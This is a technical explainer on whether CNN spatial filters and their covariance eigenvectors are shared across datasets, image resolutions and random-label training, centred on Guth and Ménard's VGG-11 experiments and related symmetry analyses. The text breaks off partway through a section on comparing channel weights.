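# Do Convolutional Networks Learn the Same Filters Whatever the Dataset, Resolution or Labels?

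## What a convolutional filter is and how two sets of filters are compared

A convolutional neural network is a program that processes images, and other data laid out on a grid, through a stack of layers. Each layer slides small grids of numbers, called filters or kernels, over its input. Training sets these numbers by starting from random values and adjusting them in small steps until the network's outputs match the labels of a large set of example images. One would expect the resulting filters to depend on the images and labels, since telling breeds of dog apart is a different task from telling ships from trucks.

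That dependence is hard to find in the first layer. In 2012 Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton published AlexNet, which won that year's ImageNet image-recognition contest and made deep convolutional networks the standard tool of computer vision. Many of its first-layer filters looked like small striped patches, which respond to edges at one orientation, and others looked like blobs of colour. Later networks had them too. Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014) noted in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* that the stripes (called Gabor filters, after the function they resemble) and the blobs appear with different datasets and training objectives, including some that use no labels. They are so common that practitioners suspect a software bug or badly chosen settings when they are missing. The last layer must differ from task to task because each of its outputs stands for one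 class, so the layers in between presumably grow more specialized with depth.

This was a judgement by eye about one layer, whose filters are easy to look at because its input channels are red, green and blue. Extending the comparison to deeper layers, or measuring the similarity, requires a definition of when two sets of filters count as the same.

### The convolutional layer

A layer receives a number of channels, C_in, and produces a number of channels, C_out. A channel is a grid of numbers. The first layer of a network for colour images has three input channels, while deeper layers often have hundreds. To compute one number in one output channel, the layer takes the patch of input that the filter covers, multiplies each number in it by the corresponding weight, and adds up the products over all positions in the patch and all input channels. It then shifts the filter and repeats the sum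 with the same weights. Howard, Zhu and colleagues (2017), in *MobileNets*, write this, for input F, output G and weights K, as

G(x, y, n) = Σ K(i, j, m, n) · F(x + i − 1, y + j − 1, m)

where i and j run over the k × k positions of the filter, m runs over the input channels and n is the output channel.

The weights therefore form a four-index array, or weight tensor, of size C_out × C_in × k × k. Each pair of output and input channels is linked by a single k × k grid of weights, called a spatial filter. A layer with 3×3 filters, 512 input channels and 512 output channels has 512 × 512 = 262,144 spatial filters and about 2.36 million weights.

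A convolutional layer compares neighbouring positions within a channel and mixes channels at the same time. Guth and Ménard (2024), in *On the universality of neural encodings in CNNs*, describe the two as entangled in one linear operation, so the weights alone do not show how much each contributes. Writing each spatial filter as a weighted sum of a few fixed k × k patterns separates the two. The patterns hold the spatial part, and the coefficients, one per pattern for each pair of channels, are the channel weights, which set how strongly each input channel feeds each output channel. The rewriting is exact with k² independent patterns. With fewer, it is an approximation whose quality depends on the filters.

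A depthwise convolution builds this separation into the network. It applies one spatial filter to each channel and does not sum across channels. A 1×1 or "pointwise" convolution then forms weighted sums of the channels at each position, without using neighbouring positions. For the 512-channel layer above, the pair needs 4,608 spatial weights and 262,144 channel weights, about 0.27 million in total, compared with 2.36 million for the standard layer. It needs fewer weights because each input channel has one spatial filter instead of 512, which restricts what the layer can compute. When Howard and colleagues replaced the standard convolutions in their network with depthwise and pointwise pairs, accuracy on ImageNet fell only slightly, from 71.7 to 70.6 percent. In the resulting network, the 3×3 depthwise filters hold 1.06 percent of the parameters and the 1×1 convolutions hold 74.59 percent,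 so a finding about the spatial filters of such a network applies to only about one in a hundred of its weights.

### Patches, covariance and eigenvectors

A k × k spatial filter is a list of k² numbers, and so is the patch of a single channel that it covers. A layer supplies thousands of such lists, and the natural way to describe thousands of lists is statistical. Filters with only three pixels in a row keep the arithmetic small. Take these patterns, each divided by its length so that its squared entries sum to 1:

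- (1, 1, 1)/√3, the flat pattern, which responds to overall brightness;
- (1, 0, −1)/√2, the slope, which responds to a difference between the two ends, a one-dimensional edge;
- (1, −2, 1)/√6, the bump, which responds to a middle pixel that differs from its neighbours.

Any two of the three filters are perpendicular, meaning that the products of their matching entries add up to zero. Every three-pixel filter can therefore be written as a weighted sum of the three in exactly one way.

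In a hypothetical example, every filter in two large populations is a random blend of the three patterns. The amounts of the three patterns vary independently around zero, and the populations differ only in how widely those amounts vary.

| Pattern | Variance in population A | Variance in population B |
|---|---|---|
| Flat (1, 1, 1) | 4 | 1 |
| Slope (1, 0, −1) | 1 | 4 |
| Bump (1, −2, 1) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

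Adding up one standard deviation of each pattern shows what a typical filter in each population looks like. For population A, the sum is roughly (2.07, 0.75, 0.65). All three weights are positive, so the filter takes a weighted average and blurs the image. For population B, the sum is roughly (2.20, 0.17, −0.63), a filter that subtracts the right-hand pixel from the left-hand one and picks out edges. Someone comparing the two layers by eye would conclude that they had learned different things.

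The covariance matrix records how the weights vary together. Its entry in row i and column j is the average, over the population, of the product of weight i and weight j (the weights average zero here, so there is no mean to subtract). Population A has the rows

(1.875, 1.25, 0.875), (1.25, 1.5, 1.25), (0.875, 1.25, 1.875)

and population B has the rows

(2.375, 0.25, −1.625), (0.25, 0.5, 0.25), (−1.625, 0.25, 2.375).

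The two end weights tend to have the same sign in A and opposite signs in B. The two covariance matrices look as different as the filters do, but they have the same eigenvectors. An eigenvector of a matrix is a direction that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. Multiplying A's matrix by (1, 1, 1) gives (4, 4, 4), so the eigenvalue is 4. A's matrix leaves (1, 0, −1) unchanged and scales (1, −2, 1) by 0.25. B's matrix scales the same three patterns by 1, 4 and 0.25. The factors match the variances used to build the populations because each eigenvalue of a covariance matrix equals the population's variance along that eigenvector.

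The same method works for real filters, but the matrices are larger. A 3×3 filter has nine positions, so its covariance matrix is 9×9 and has nine eigenvectors. A 7×7 filter has a 49×49 matrix. Guth and Ménard compute one such matrix per layer by averaging over all C_out × C_in pairs of channels. *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters* (Trockman, Willmott and Kolter, 2022) does the same for depthwise filters. Each eigenvector has one entry per position, so it can be drawn as a k × k picture, and these pictures are called the spatial eigenvectors of the layer.

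Applying the same calculation to many small patches cut from the training images gives the patches' eigenvectors, which are their principal components. Chowers and Weiss (2022), in *What do CNNs Learn in the First Layer and Why?*, use these components as axes for describing first-layer filters. Filters and patches have entries for the same positions, so the two sets of directions can be compared directly.

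Comparing channel weights between networks requires matching up the channels first. The top-left entry of a filter means the same thing in every network, but the seventeenth channel of a hidden layer has no fixed counterpart in a network that started from different random weights.

### Three senses of "the same filters"

"The networks learned the same filters" can mean that they share individual filters, so that each filter in one network closely matches a filter in the other, perhaps at a different place in the list. It can also mean that they share eigenvectors, so that the two layers use the same basic patterns, or that they share eigenvalues, so that each pattern is equally strong in both. Sharing individual filters guarantees shared eigenvectors and eigenvalues, but layers can share eigenvectors, eigenvalues or both without sharing individual filters.

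Populations A and B have the same eigenvectors, but not the same eigenvalue for each one. Sorted by size, the eigenvalues of both are 4, 1 and 0.25, so a program that compared only the sorted lists would report a perfect match. However, the 4 belongs to the flat pattern in A and to the slope in B. Equal eigenvalues are informative only if they belong to the same pattern in both populations.

Two layers can have the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues without sharing a single filter. For example, one layer might have the filters (1, 0, −1) and (1, 1, 1), and another (2, 1, 0)/√2 and (0, 1, 2)/√2. The second pair is the sum and difference of the first pair, rescaled. Both pairs have the same averaged products of weights, and therefore the same eigenvectors and eigenvalues, and a later layer could recover either pair's outputs from the other's by adding and subtracting. In a real network, a nonlinear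 step follows the filters, so the equivalence is no longer exact. One reason Chowers and Weiss give for not comparing neurons one by one is that two representations can differ in every neuron and still be rotations of each other. Looking at filters individually can therefore hide an agreement between layers. *What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?* (Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, 2020) shows a random selection of first-layer filters next to the eigenvectors of the whole population, and the structure is plain in the eigenvectors but not obvious in the filters.

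If two eigenvalues are equal, every blend of the two corresponding patterns is also an eigenvector, so the pair a computer returns is arbitrary. If the eigenvalues are close, a little noise can mix the patterns or swap their order. Guth and Ménard report neighbouring eigenvectors that appear in reversed order for this reason. Such a reversal is not evidence that two networks learned different patterns.

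Symmetry alone also produces some agreement. If each filter in a population of three-pixel filters is as common as its mirror image, (1, 0, −1) must be an eigenvector, because it is the only pattern that changes sign under reflection. The other two eigenvectors then have equal end weights, so the data determine only the middle weight relative to the ends. Photographs look much the same when mirrored, and many training procedures flip them at random, so learned filters should have roughly this symmetry. Larger filters leave more room for disagreement, but shared symmetry still accounts for part of any match between spatial eigenvectors. The strengths of the patterns can differ even when the eigenvectors match.

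### Untrained filters as the baseline

To learn about training from any of these comparisons, we have to know what the filters looked like before it. Trockman and colleagues point out that the usual ways of initializing a network control only the variance of individual weights. Each weight is an independent random draw with the same variance, σ². Two different weights then have covariance zero, so the covariance matrix has σ² along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. This matrix multiplies every vector by σ², so every direction is an eigenvector and the cloud of untrained filters has the same variance in every direction.

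Maennel and colleagues' definition of agreement between two covariance matrices covers this case. They call a matrix A aligned with a matrix B if each eigenspace of B (the set of all directions that share one eigenvalue) lies inside an eigenspace of A. When all eigenvalues are distinct, this just means that A and B have the same eigenvectors. The relation is not symmetric. The covariance matrix of untrained filters is aligned with every covariance matrix, since its single eigenspace contains all directions, but only multiples of itself are aligned with it. Alignment is therefore trivially true before training, and the interesting finding is that it persists once the eigenvalues have moved apart.

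A real layer has finitely many filters, so their measured covariance deviates slightly from the ideal. A program will return some eigenvectors for an untrained layer, but they arise by chance and change with the random seed. Chowers and Weiss measured the strength of untrained first-layer filters along each principal component of the image patches and found it approximately constant. So if two networks that started from different seeds end up with matching eigenvectors, the match arose during training. The images, labels, architecture and optimizer could all have contributed, and the experiments separate these factors by changing one while holding the others as fixed as possible.

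### CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNet

Most of the comparisons use the same few collections of labelled photographs. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes two of them. CIFAR10 has 60,000 colour images of 32×32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. CIFAR100 has the same number of images at the same size, but in 100 narrower classes of 600 images each, grouped into 20 broader categories such as "fish" or "household furniture". Both are labelled subsets of an older collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. If networks trained on CIFAR10 and CIFAR100 learn similar filters, that is therefore stronger evidence that the filters don't depend on the classes than that they don't depend on the source of the images.

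ImageNet is a more independent test. The version researchers normally use comes from the yearly contest described in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). It has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, with 732 to 1,300 per class, plus 50,000 validation and 100,000 test images. The photographs come from Flickr and other search engines. Many of the classes are fine-grained, including 120 breeds of dog. The original images vary in size, and researchers usually scale and crop them to 224×224 pixels.

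ImageNet and CIFAR images usually differ in resolution as well as content, so some experiments shrink ImageNet to 32×32 to separate the two effects. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) describe such a version, which keeps all the images and classes, in *A Downsampled Variant of ImageNet as an Alternative to the CIFAR datasets*. Each image has about 50 times fewer pixels than usual, and squeezing every picture into a square also changes the proportions of objects. Fine texture disappears because each remaining pixel stands for a block of about 7×7 pixels at the usual resolution. A 3×3 filter on the small image therefore spans roughly what a 21×21 filter would span on the large one, and the edges within that span belong to limbs, wheels and horizons more often than to fur or bark.

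Images shrunk to 32×32 pixels keep much of what identifies their objects. The best network that Chrabaszcz and colleagues trained on them left the correct class out of its five best guesses for 18.87 percent of the test images, close to AlexNet's 18.2 percent on full-sized ones. This comparison favors the small images, because the network's design was much newer than AlexNet's. At 64×64 pixels, the best error was 12.64 percent. Shrinking the images also hurts some classes more than others. At 32×32, one network recognized every trolleybus in the validation set but only 26 percent of the plastic bags.

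### Training on random labels

Changing the dataset changes both the images and the labels, so to learn what the labels contribute, one has to change them alone. The most extreme way to do that is to make them meaningless. In random-label training, each training image is assigned a random class, which it keeps throughout training. One picture of a frog may be labeled a truck and another a bird. In the formal version of Maennel and colleagues, the images are drawn independently from some distribution, and the labels are drawn from a finite set, independently of each other and of the images. The labels stay fixed so that the network can memorize them, since there would be nothing to fit if they changed on every pass through the data.

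Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) adapted the procedure from the randomization tests of classical statistics in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*. They studied generalization, a network's ability to classify images that were not in its training set, and did not examine filters. They trained a small version of Inception, a convolutional network from Google, on CIFAR10. With true labels and without regularization (extra measures against memorizing), it classified every training image and 85.75 percent of the test images correctly. With random labels it again fitted every training image, but its test accuracy was 9.78 percent, about what guessing among ten classes would give. On ImageNet, a full-sized Inception network reproduced 95.20 percent of more than a million random labels drawn from 1,000 classes. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor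 longer than fitting true ones, and Zhang and colleagues did not retune the training settings.

The result conflicts with the textbook account that a model generalizes because it is too simple to fit arbitrary labels. Theorists are still working to explain it. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), for example, uses the same contrast between true and random labels to study why fitting the training data perfectly does not ruin a network's predictions.

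The experiment can also help show whether filters depend on labels. Random labels carry no information about what an image contains. If a network trained on them develops the same spatial eigenvectors as one trained on true labels, then producing those eigenvectors does not require knowledge of object categories, and the explanation must lie in the images and the training procedure. If some other part of the network differs, the labels are the most likely cause. In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, and the networks still fitted the labels. Memorizing does not require edge detectors, so if they appear when a network is trained on photographs with random labels, the photographs helped produce them.

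The inference is weaker if more than the labels changes, as may happen in practice. Networks take longer to fit random labels, and researchers sometimes adjust other settings to help. When Guth and Ménard tested spatial filters under random labels, they doubled the training time, raised the initial learning rate (the size of the adjustment steps) from 0.005 to 0.02 and removed batch normalization, a step that rescales the numbers passing between layers.

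Data augmentation can make random labels informative. If a training procedure crops and flips each image in many ways and gives every version the same random label, the label marks those versions as belonging together. Maennel and colleagues regard this as a weak form of supervision and leave augmentation out of their experiments. They note that random-label training with a separate label for every image and heavy augmentation becomes, in the limit, Exemplar-CNN, an existing method for learning from images without human labels. Guth and Ménard switched augmentation off when they examined spatial filters but kept it on for channel weights, so their two sets of random-label results come from somewhat different procedures.

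## Spatial filters of VGG networks trained on CIFAR10, CIFAR100, ImageNet and random labels

In a workshop paper at the 2024 International Conference on Learning Representations, Guth and Ménard tested whether a layer's spatial eigenvectors depend on the training data. They trained versions of one network with different filter sizes, images, resolutions and labels, and drew the leading spatial eigenvectors of each layer as small pictures. From the second layer on, much the same patterns appear in every network. But part of that agreement would arise in any network trained on roughly symmetric images, and some of the comparisons changed several things at once.

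### The networks and their training

The network is VGG-11, from a family that Simonyan and Zisserman built by stacking convolutional layers with 3×3 filters. It has eight such layers, each followed by a rectifier (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Max pooling between some of the layers halves the width and height of the feature maps by keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 block.

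Guth and Ménard simplified this design. They removed the learned constants that a layer normally adds to its outputs, and they moved batch normalization, without its learned parameters, from before the rectifier to after it. These changes had a negligible effect on accuracy. Guth and Ménard also replaced the small multi-layer classifier at the end with a single linear layer, so that almost all the weights are in the convolutions. According to their appendix, however, the ImageNet runs at 224×224 pixels kept a multi-layer classifier. The runs at 224×224 and 32×32 therefore differ in their last layers as well as in resolution.

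Guth and Ménard trained the networks on true labels for 90 epochs (passes through the data), using random crops and horizontal flips of the images. The learning rate started at 0.005 and fell tenfold every 30 epochs. They did not use weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights toward zero, so a good part of the random initialization probably survives in the trained filters. If that part is independent of what training added, it raises all the eigenvalues equally and does not change the eigenvectors. It does obscure the weak eigenvectors, because much of the shape of any pattern only slightly stronger than this background is random. Only the leading eigenvectors are therefore worth comparing, and Guth and Ménard show the first nine for filters larger than 3×3.

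### Layers and filter sizes

The first comparison used ImageNet at 224×224 pixels and 7×7 filters, which are easier to interpret than VGG's usual 3×3. The individual filters looked smooth and repetitive, and the eigenvectors were much more orderly than one would expect from the filters. The same patterns recur from the second layer to the eighth, and a few of them dominate. Guth and Ménard later built a network whose only spatial filters were the first five patterns and their negatives. These filters were frozen throughout training, and the network recovered most of the original accuracy.

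The layers' covariance matrices differ mainly in their eigenvalues. Like the hypothetical populations A and B, the layers blend the same patterns in different strengths. The pictures appear in order of eigenvalue, and Guth and Ménard mention only occasional swaps between neighbouring ranks, so the order of the patterns by strength is roughly the same across layers. Their statement about eigenvalues covers layers of one network, and they do not compare spatial eigenvalues between datasets, or between true and random labels.

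All the patterns widen slightly with depth. Trockman and colleagues noticed a similar trend in depthwise networks, where filter covariances concentrate near the centre in early layers and spread out in later ones. A wider pattern is strictly a different eigenvector, so the layers share a set of shapes whose scale grows slowly with depth.

The first layer's eigenvectors differ from the common set, and Guth and Ménard show them separately without explaining why. The first layer is the only one that receives raw colour images instead of the rectified output of other filters. It also has far fewer spatial filters, with 192 from its three input and 64 output channels, compared with 8,192 in the second layer and 262,144 in each of the last three. That is a small sample for estimating a 49×49 covariance matrix. The exception is awkward because the first layer is where people originally noticed that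 networks learn similar filters, and where theory has the most to offer.

Networks with 3×3 and 5×5 filters gave patterns that visibly correspond to the 7×7 ones. Guth and Ménard infer that whatever produces the eigenvectors does not depend on depth or filter size. The comparison is loose because the eigenvectors have 9, 25 and 49 entries, and one would have to resize them before calculating how well they match.

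### Three datasets at 32×32 pixels

Guth and Ménard shrank ImageNet to 32×32 pixels, the size of the CIFAR images, and trained one network each on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and the small ImageNet. The same set of patterns appeared in all three networks and at different depths, and it resembled the set from full-sized ImageNet. The datasets ranged from ten to 1,000 classes, so the particular categories and how finely they are divided don't seem to matter much.

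The patterns at 32×32 are somewhat noisier and occupy a smaller area of the filter. Only the first six layers are informative, because VGG-11's pooling steps reduce such small images to maps of 2×2 pixels in the last two layers. Wherever a 3×3 filter is centred on such a map, five of its nine positions fall outside, where the network fills in zeros, so the outer weights have little to learn from. A milder form of the same effect may contribute to the smaller patterns in earlier layers, although Guth and Ménard simply regard the shrinkage as expected at lower resolution.

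Shrinking the images changes little else, even though each filter then covers a much larger part of the scene. The statistics of photographs may explain why. The strength of spatial frequencies in natural images follows an inverse power law, with most of the energy in slow variations across the image (Frija-Altarac and Toews, 2025, *The Mechanics of CNN Filtering with Rectification*). A power law has no characteristic scale, so it keeps its form when an image shrinks. A small patch of a reduced photograph therefore has roughly the same statistics as a small patch of the original, even though it shows different things.

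This explanation would not extend to images with a different spectrum, and the experiment did not include any. All three datasets consist of natural photographs, and two of them come from the same source. The result supports the claim that the choice of photographs makes little difference, but line drawings, text or medical scans might give different patterns.

Guth and Ménard also made the comparison by eye. They define a numerical similarity for channel weights but report none for the spatial patterns. A whole series of recognizably matching pictures cannot be due to chance, because two random directions in 49 dimensions typically have a cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle between them) of about 1/√49, or 0.14. But it is much harder to judge by eye how close a match is. For example, all three rows of the Prewitt edge filter are (−1, 0, 1), while the Sobel edge filter doubles the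 middle row to (−2, 0, 2). The two filters are hard to tell apart as small grey pictures, although they lie 19 degrees apart, with a cosine similarity of 0.94.

A numerical measure of similarity would not settle everything either. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) cites recent work in which the apparent convergence of networks' representations, the activations that images produce, depended on the choice of metric. Comparisons of weights may be less sensitive to the metric, but nobody has checked this for spatial eigenvectors.

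### Random labels on ImageNet

Guth and Ménard ran the random-label experiment on ImageNet at 224×224 pixels. They found the same patterns, slightly distorted, and concluded that a network can learn most of the spatial eigenvectors without labels.

The random-label run also differed from the true-label run in augmentation, batch normalization, learning rate and training time. Guth and Ménard do not report how many of the random labels the network fit.

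These extra changes barely weaken the main finding. If the patterns persist under new labels and four changes to the training procedure, they are presumably robust to each of them, unless several large effects happened to cancel. The distortion is harder to interpret because any of the changes could have caused it. The removal of augmentation is a plausible cause. Horizontal flips make the training set mirror-symmetric on average, and without them the filters can reflect any left-right imbalance in the photographs. The random crops that Guth and Ménard used for ImageNet also vary in size before being scaled to 224×224, so dropping them changes the mix of scales in the training images. A run with true labels and all the other random-label settings would show whether the labels themselves cause any distortion, but the paper does not include one.

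### How much symmetry alone would produce

Guth and Ménard mention symmetry as a possible source of the common patterns. They cite several researchers who proposed that the data's symmetries determine some properties of a network's weights. For 3×3 filters, one can count exactly how much these symmetries would determine.

A square has eight symmetries: four rotations, including the one by zero degrees, and four reflections. Suppose applying any of these moves to every filter in a layer leaves the covariance matrix unchanged. Then rotating or reflecting an eigenvector gives an eigenvector with the same eigenvalue. An eigenvector whose eigenvalue is unique can therefore only stay the same or change sign under each move. Any other eigenvector belongs to a group of patterns that have equal eigenvalues and turn into one another under these moves.

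*Steerable CNNs* (Cohen and Welling, 2016) derives how the space of 3×3 filters splits under these eight moves. In the table, slashes separate the three rows of a filter, and letters stand for numbers that the symmetry does not determine.

| Behaviour under the eight moves | Patterns | Free angles | Free eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged by all of them | Three perpendicular patterns of the form (c, s, c / s, m, s / c, s, c) | 3 | 3 |
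| Changes sign under a quarter turn but not when mirrored left to right | (0, 1, 0 / −1, 0, −1 / 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| Changes sign under a quarter turn and when mirrored left to right | (1, 0, −1 / 0, 0, 0 / −1, 0, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| Turns into another slope under a quarter turn | Two perpendicular slopes of the form (−a, 0, a / −b, 0, b / −a, 0, a), each with its quarter-turned copy | 1 | 2 |

Without any symmetry, a set of nine perpendicular directions has 9 × 8 / 2 = 36 free angles, one for each pair of directions. Symmetry prevents patterns in different rows of the table from mixing, so only the angles within a row remain. The patterns that no move changes span three dimensions, and a perpendicular basis of three dimensions has three free angles. The patterns in the second and third rows have nothing to mix with, so symmetry determines them completely. Among the slopes, one angle sets the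 weight of the corners relative to the sides, and a quarter turn then gives the vertical versions. In total, 4 of the 36 angles remain free. (This ignores the choice within each pair of slopes. Their eigenvalues are equal, so two diagonal slopes would serve as well as a horizontal and a vertical one.)

Two networks that share only the symmetry of their training images could thus still agree on most of what defines a set of 3×3 eigenvectors. For slopes, symmetry leaves just one angle undetermined. The Prewitt and Sobel filters differ only in this angle, and the difference is hard to see. Pictures of 3×3 eigenvectors are therefore weak evidence that networks share anything beyond symmetry.

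Larger filters are a harder test because symmetry leaves more angles free. By the same count, 36 of 300 angles are free for 5×5 filters and 144 of 1,176 for 7×7 filters. The proportion stays close to one in eight, but 144 free angles give two networks much more room to differ, and at 7×7 symmetry no longer determines any single pattern completely. Guth and Ménard's 7×7 patterns still look alike from layer to layer, although the nine leading eigenvectors out of 49 test only some of those angles.

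Symmetry does not determine the order of the patterns either. The seven free eigenvalues of a 3×3 layer could come in 5,040 orders, yet the order is roughly the same across the networks. Smoothness probably explains much of this, as well as the remaining angles. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar values, so slowly varying patterns carry most of the variance in the images, and they may well do so in the filters too.

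Natural images have the full symmetry of the square only approximately. Flipping makes left and right equivalent, but photographs usually have the sky at the top and the ground at the bottom, so a quarter turn makes them look wrong. Left-right mirror symmetry alone would leave 18 of the 36 angles free. Approximate symmetry may also explain some of the swapped ranks. Under exact symmetry, a horizontal slope and its vertical copy have equal eigenvalues. Under approximate symmetry, the two eigenvalues are close, and either slope can rank first.

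In deeper layers, it is less obvious that the filters should be symmetric, because a single channel may respond only to edges of one orientation. An experiment in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (Bökman and Kahl, 2023) helps explain how the symmetry persists. They trained VGG-11 networks on CIFAR10 and searched for a reordering of each layer's filters that matched them with their mirror images. When the training objective explicitly rewarded equal outputs for an image and its flipped copy, nearly every first-layer filter was either symmetric or paired with a mirror-image filter. With ordinary flip augmentation, the pairs were still present but matched less closely.

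If the match were perfect throughout a network, mirroring all the filters of a layer would have the same effect as reordering its input and output channels. Guth and Ménard's covariance matrix averages over all pairs of channels, so reordering them does not change it. A layer can therefore contain many one-sided filters and still have a mirror-symmetric covariance matrix.

### Fourier patterns in invariant networks

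Guth and Ménard cite work on symmetry by Marchetti, Hillar and colleagues, whose *Harmonics of Learning* (2023) proves that, under certain conditions, a network whose output does not change under a group of symmetries must have weights that are Fourier patterns of that group. This theorem is about the weights of individual neurons, which would make it a stronger result than one about averages over a layer.

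The idea is easiest to follow for a signal of d numbers arranged in a circle. Suppose a neuron's output stays the same when the signal shifts around the circle. Shifting the signal one way has the same effect as shifting the weights the other way, so the shifted weights compute the same function as the originals. The theorem applies to models in which two sets of weights of equal length can compute the same function only if one is the other multiplied by a phase, a complex number of length 1. Shifting the weights therefore multiplies them by a phase. Only waves with a whole number of cycles around the circle behave this way, so the weight at position g must be u·e^(−2πikg/d), for some constant u and whole number k. The general theorem replaces the shifts with any finite group, including the eight symmetries of a square.

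The patterns in the table above are closely related to these waves. The four side pixels of a 3×3 filter form a circle, and rotating the filter by a quarter turn shifts them by one place. The Fourier waves on this circle are (1, 1, 1, 1), (1, −1, 1, −1) and (1, i, −1, −i), plus the mirror image of the last one. The first is constant, the second is the pattern in the table's second row, and the real and imaginary parts of the third are a vertical and a horizontal slope.

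The theorem still does not cover the filters of a VGG network. It requires complex weights, while VGG's are real. It also assumes that every symmetry except the identity moves every pixel, but the centre of a 3×3 filter stays in place under all eight symmetries, and each side or corner pixel stays in place under one reflection. Marchetti and colleagues expect their results to carry over to such cases to some extent, but have not worked out how. They add that, in practice, networks often learn localized patterns such as Gabor filters, which fade toward their edges, while the waves in the theorem extend across the whole domain. Their experiments used artificial signals and a training objective that directly rewarded invariance.

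Guth and Ménard's random-label run is another problem for this explanation. Without augmentation, a network that memorizes arbitrary labels gains nothing from treating a photograph and its mirror image alike. If it still develops the same spatial eigenvectors, learned invariance to flips and rotations probably doesn't produce them. The symmetry and smoothness of the images are a better explanation, since they don't depend on the labels. Maennel and colleagues' theory for the first layer under random labels also starts from input statistics.

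### Related results from 2025

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used a numerical measure to repeat the comparison of spatial eigenvectors across datasets, though several papers have examined related questions.

Frija-Altarac and Toews measured how strongly a few patterns dominate, using the discrete cosine transform, a fixed set of patterns from image compression. For three pixels in a row, the set consists of the flat, slope and bump patterns. Multiplying these in pairs, one along each axis, gives nine patterns for a 3×3 filter. In VGG16 and ResNet50, both trained on ImageNet, the flat pattern and the two simplest slopes together held 79 and 62 percent, respectively, of the energy (the sum of the squared weights) of the 3×3 filters. In untrained filters, any three of the nine patterns would hold about 33 percent. The difference between the two networks also shows that the strength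 of the patterns can vary with the architecture when the dataset is the same.

Frija-Altarac and Toews then deleted the other six patterns from all the filters. Accuracy fell sharply, but eight more epochs of training the remaining coefficients brought both networks back above 92 percent of their original accuracy. The deleted patterns were evidently of some use, but the rest of the network could largely compensate for their loss. Because the patterns were chosen in advance, the experiment does not show that they are the exact eigenvectors. On that point, Frija-Altarac and Toews rely on a 2022 analysis by Fukuzaki and Ikehara, in which the three leading principal components of VGG16's filters resemble the same flat pattern and slopes.

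In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) make a much broader claim. They argue that networks with the same architecture use a small set of shared directions in weight space whatever their task, and they describe Guth and Ménard's result as early evidence for this. In one test, they took five ResNet-50 networks, for CIFAR10, CIFAR100, ImageNet, pet breeds and satellite images, and kept only the part of each network's weights that lay along the shared directions. Average accuracy dropped from 90.89 to 87.58 percent, with the largest loss on pets, from 93.48 to 83.81 percent. Some of the five networks had been fine-tuned from existing ones, which could create overlap by itself, but a test with nine networks trained from scratch gave a similar drop, from 81.00 to 77.91 percent. These results are compatible with universal spatial patterns but don't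 test for them, because Kaushik and colleagues did not isolate the k × k part of the weights, and about two thirds of the convolutional layers in a ResNet-50 have 1×1 filters, which contain no spatial pattern.

In *On Symmetries in Convolutional Weights*, Alsallakh, Wroge and colleagues (2025) provide the most useful evidence on when the symmetry fails. They averaged all the spatial filters in a layer and measured how much this mean filter changed under the seven non-trivial rotations and reflections of the square. A population of filters that is symmetric as a whole must have a symmetric mean, so this partially checks the assumption behind the count of free angles. Untrained networks did not have the symmetry. After training on ImageNet, CIFAR or Places365, a collection of photographs of scenes, the mean filters were consistently symmetric, except in the first layer, which was again an exception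 and had lower symmetry than the rest. Mean filters beyond the first layer were also highly symmetric in a VGG-type network trained on Audio Set, a collection of sound recordings, so at least this property does not require photographs.

The architecture also affects the filters. Some ResNet layers move their filters two pixels at a time, and with the usual 224×224 images, these filters reach the zero padding only at the top and left edges. This makes the layers' mean filters lopsided. Alsallakh and colleagues describe several remedies, including training on 225×225 images, which evens out the padding. VGG networks avoid the problem because they shrink their maps by pooling, which makes clean, symmetric patterns easier to find in them. Guth and Ménard might have found less agreement between layers in a ResNet.

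The task can also affect the filters. A VGG-16 trained to count the heads visible in an image did not develop highly symmetric mean filters, although the same architecture did when trained on ImageNet. This is only one publicly shared model, and its training may have differed in other ways. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about generalizing from object classification, the only kind of task with meaningful labels that Guth and Ménard tried.

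## Channel weights of VGG networks under true and random labels

If the spatial patterns hardly change from one dataset to the next, most of what a network learns about its task must be in the channel weights. Guth and Ménard found that two networks trained on the true ImageNet labels have similar channel weights, as do two networks trained on random labels, but the channel weights of networks trained on true labels have little in common with those of networks trained on random labels. Channel weights are harder to compare than small spatial patterns, and the reliability of the result depends on the details of the method.

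### A network with frozen spatial filters

For this comparison, Guth and Ménard used their network with spatial filters fixed to the five leading spatial eigenvectors and their negatives. In each block, a depthwise convolution applies these ten filters to every input channel. After a rectifier and batch normalization, a learned 1×1 convolution mixes the resulting 10 × C_in maps into C_out output channels. Training changes only the weights of the 1×1 convolutions and the final classifier.

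The negatives are there because a rectifier discards negative numbers. If a pattern gives the response a at some position, its negative gives −a, and the rectifier turns the pair into max(a, 0) and max(−a, 0). Their difference is a and their sum is |a|, so the 1×1 convolution can use the direction of an edge's contrast or ignore it.

This network is similar to VGG but not equivalent to it. A standard convolution sums the responses from all patterns and channels before applying the rectifier, whereas this network applies the rectifier to each response separately. With this design, each layer has a single matrix of learned weights, with C_out rows and 10 × C_in columns. Each row holds the weights of one output channel, here called a neuron.

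### Why channel weights need alignment

Each column of this matrix refers to a channel that an earlier layer built up from random starting weights, so the columns have no fixed meaning. Reordering the channels would not fix this, because two networks can also spread the same information differently over their channels.

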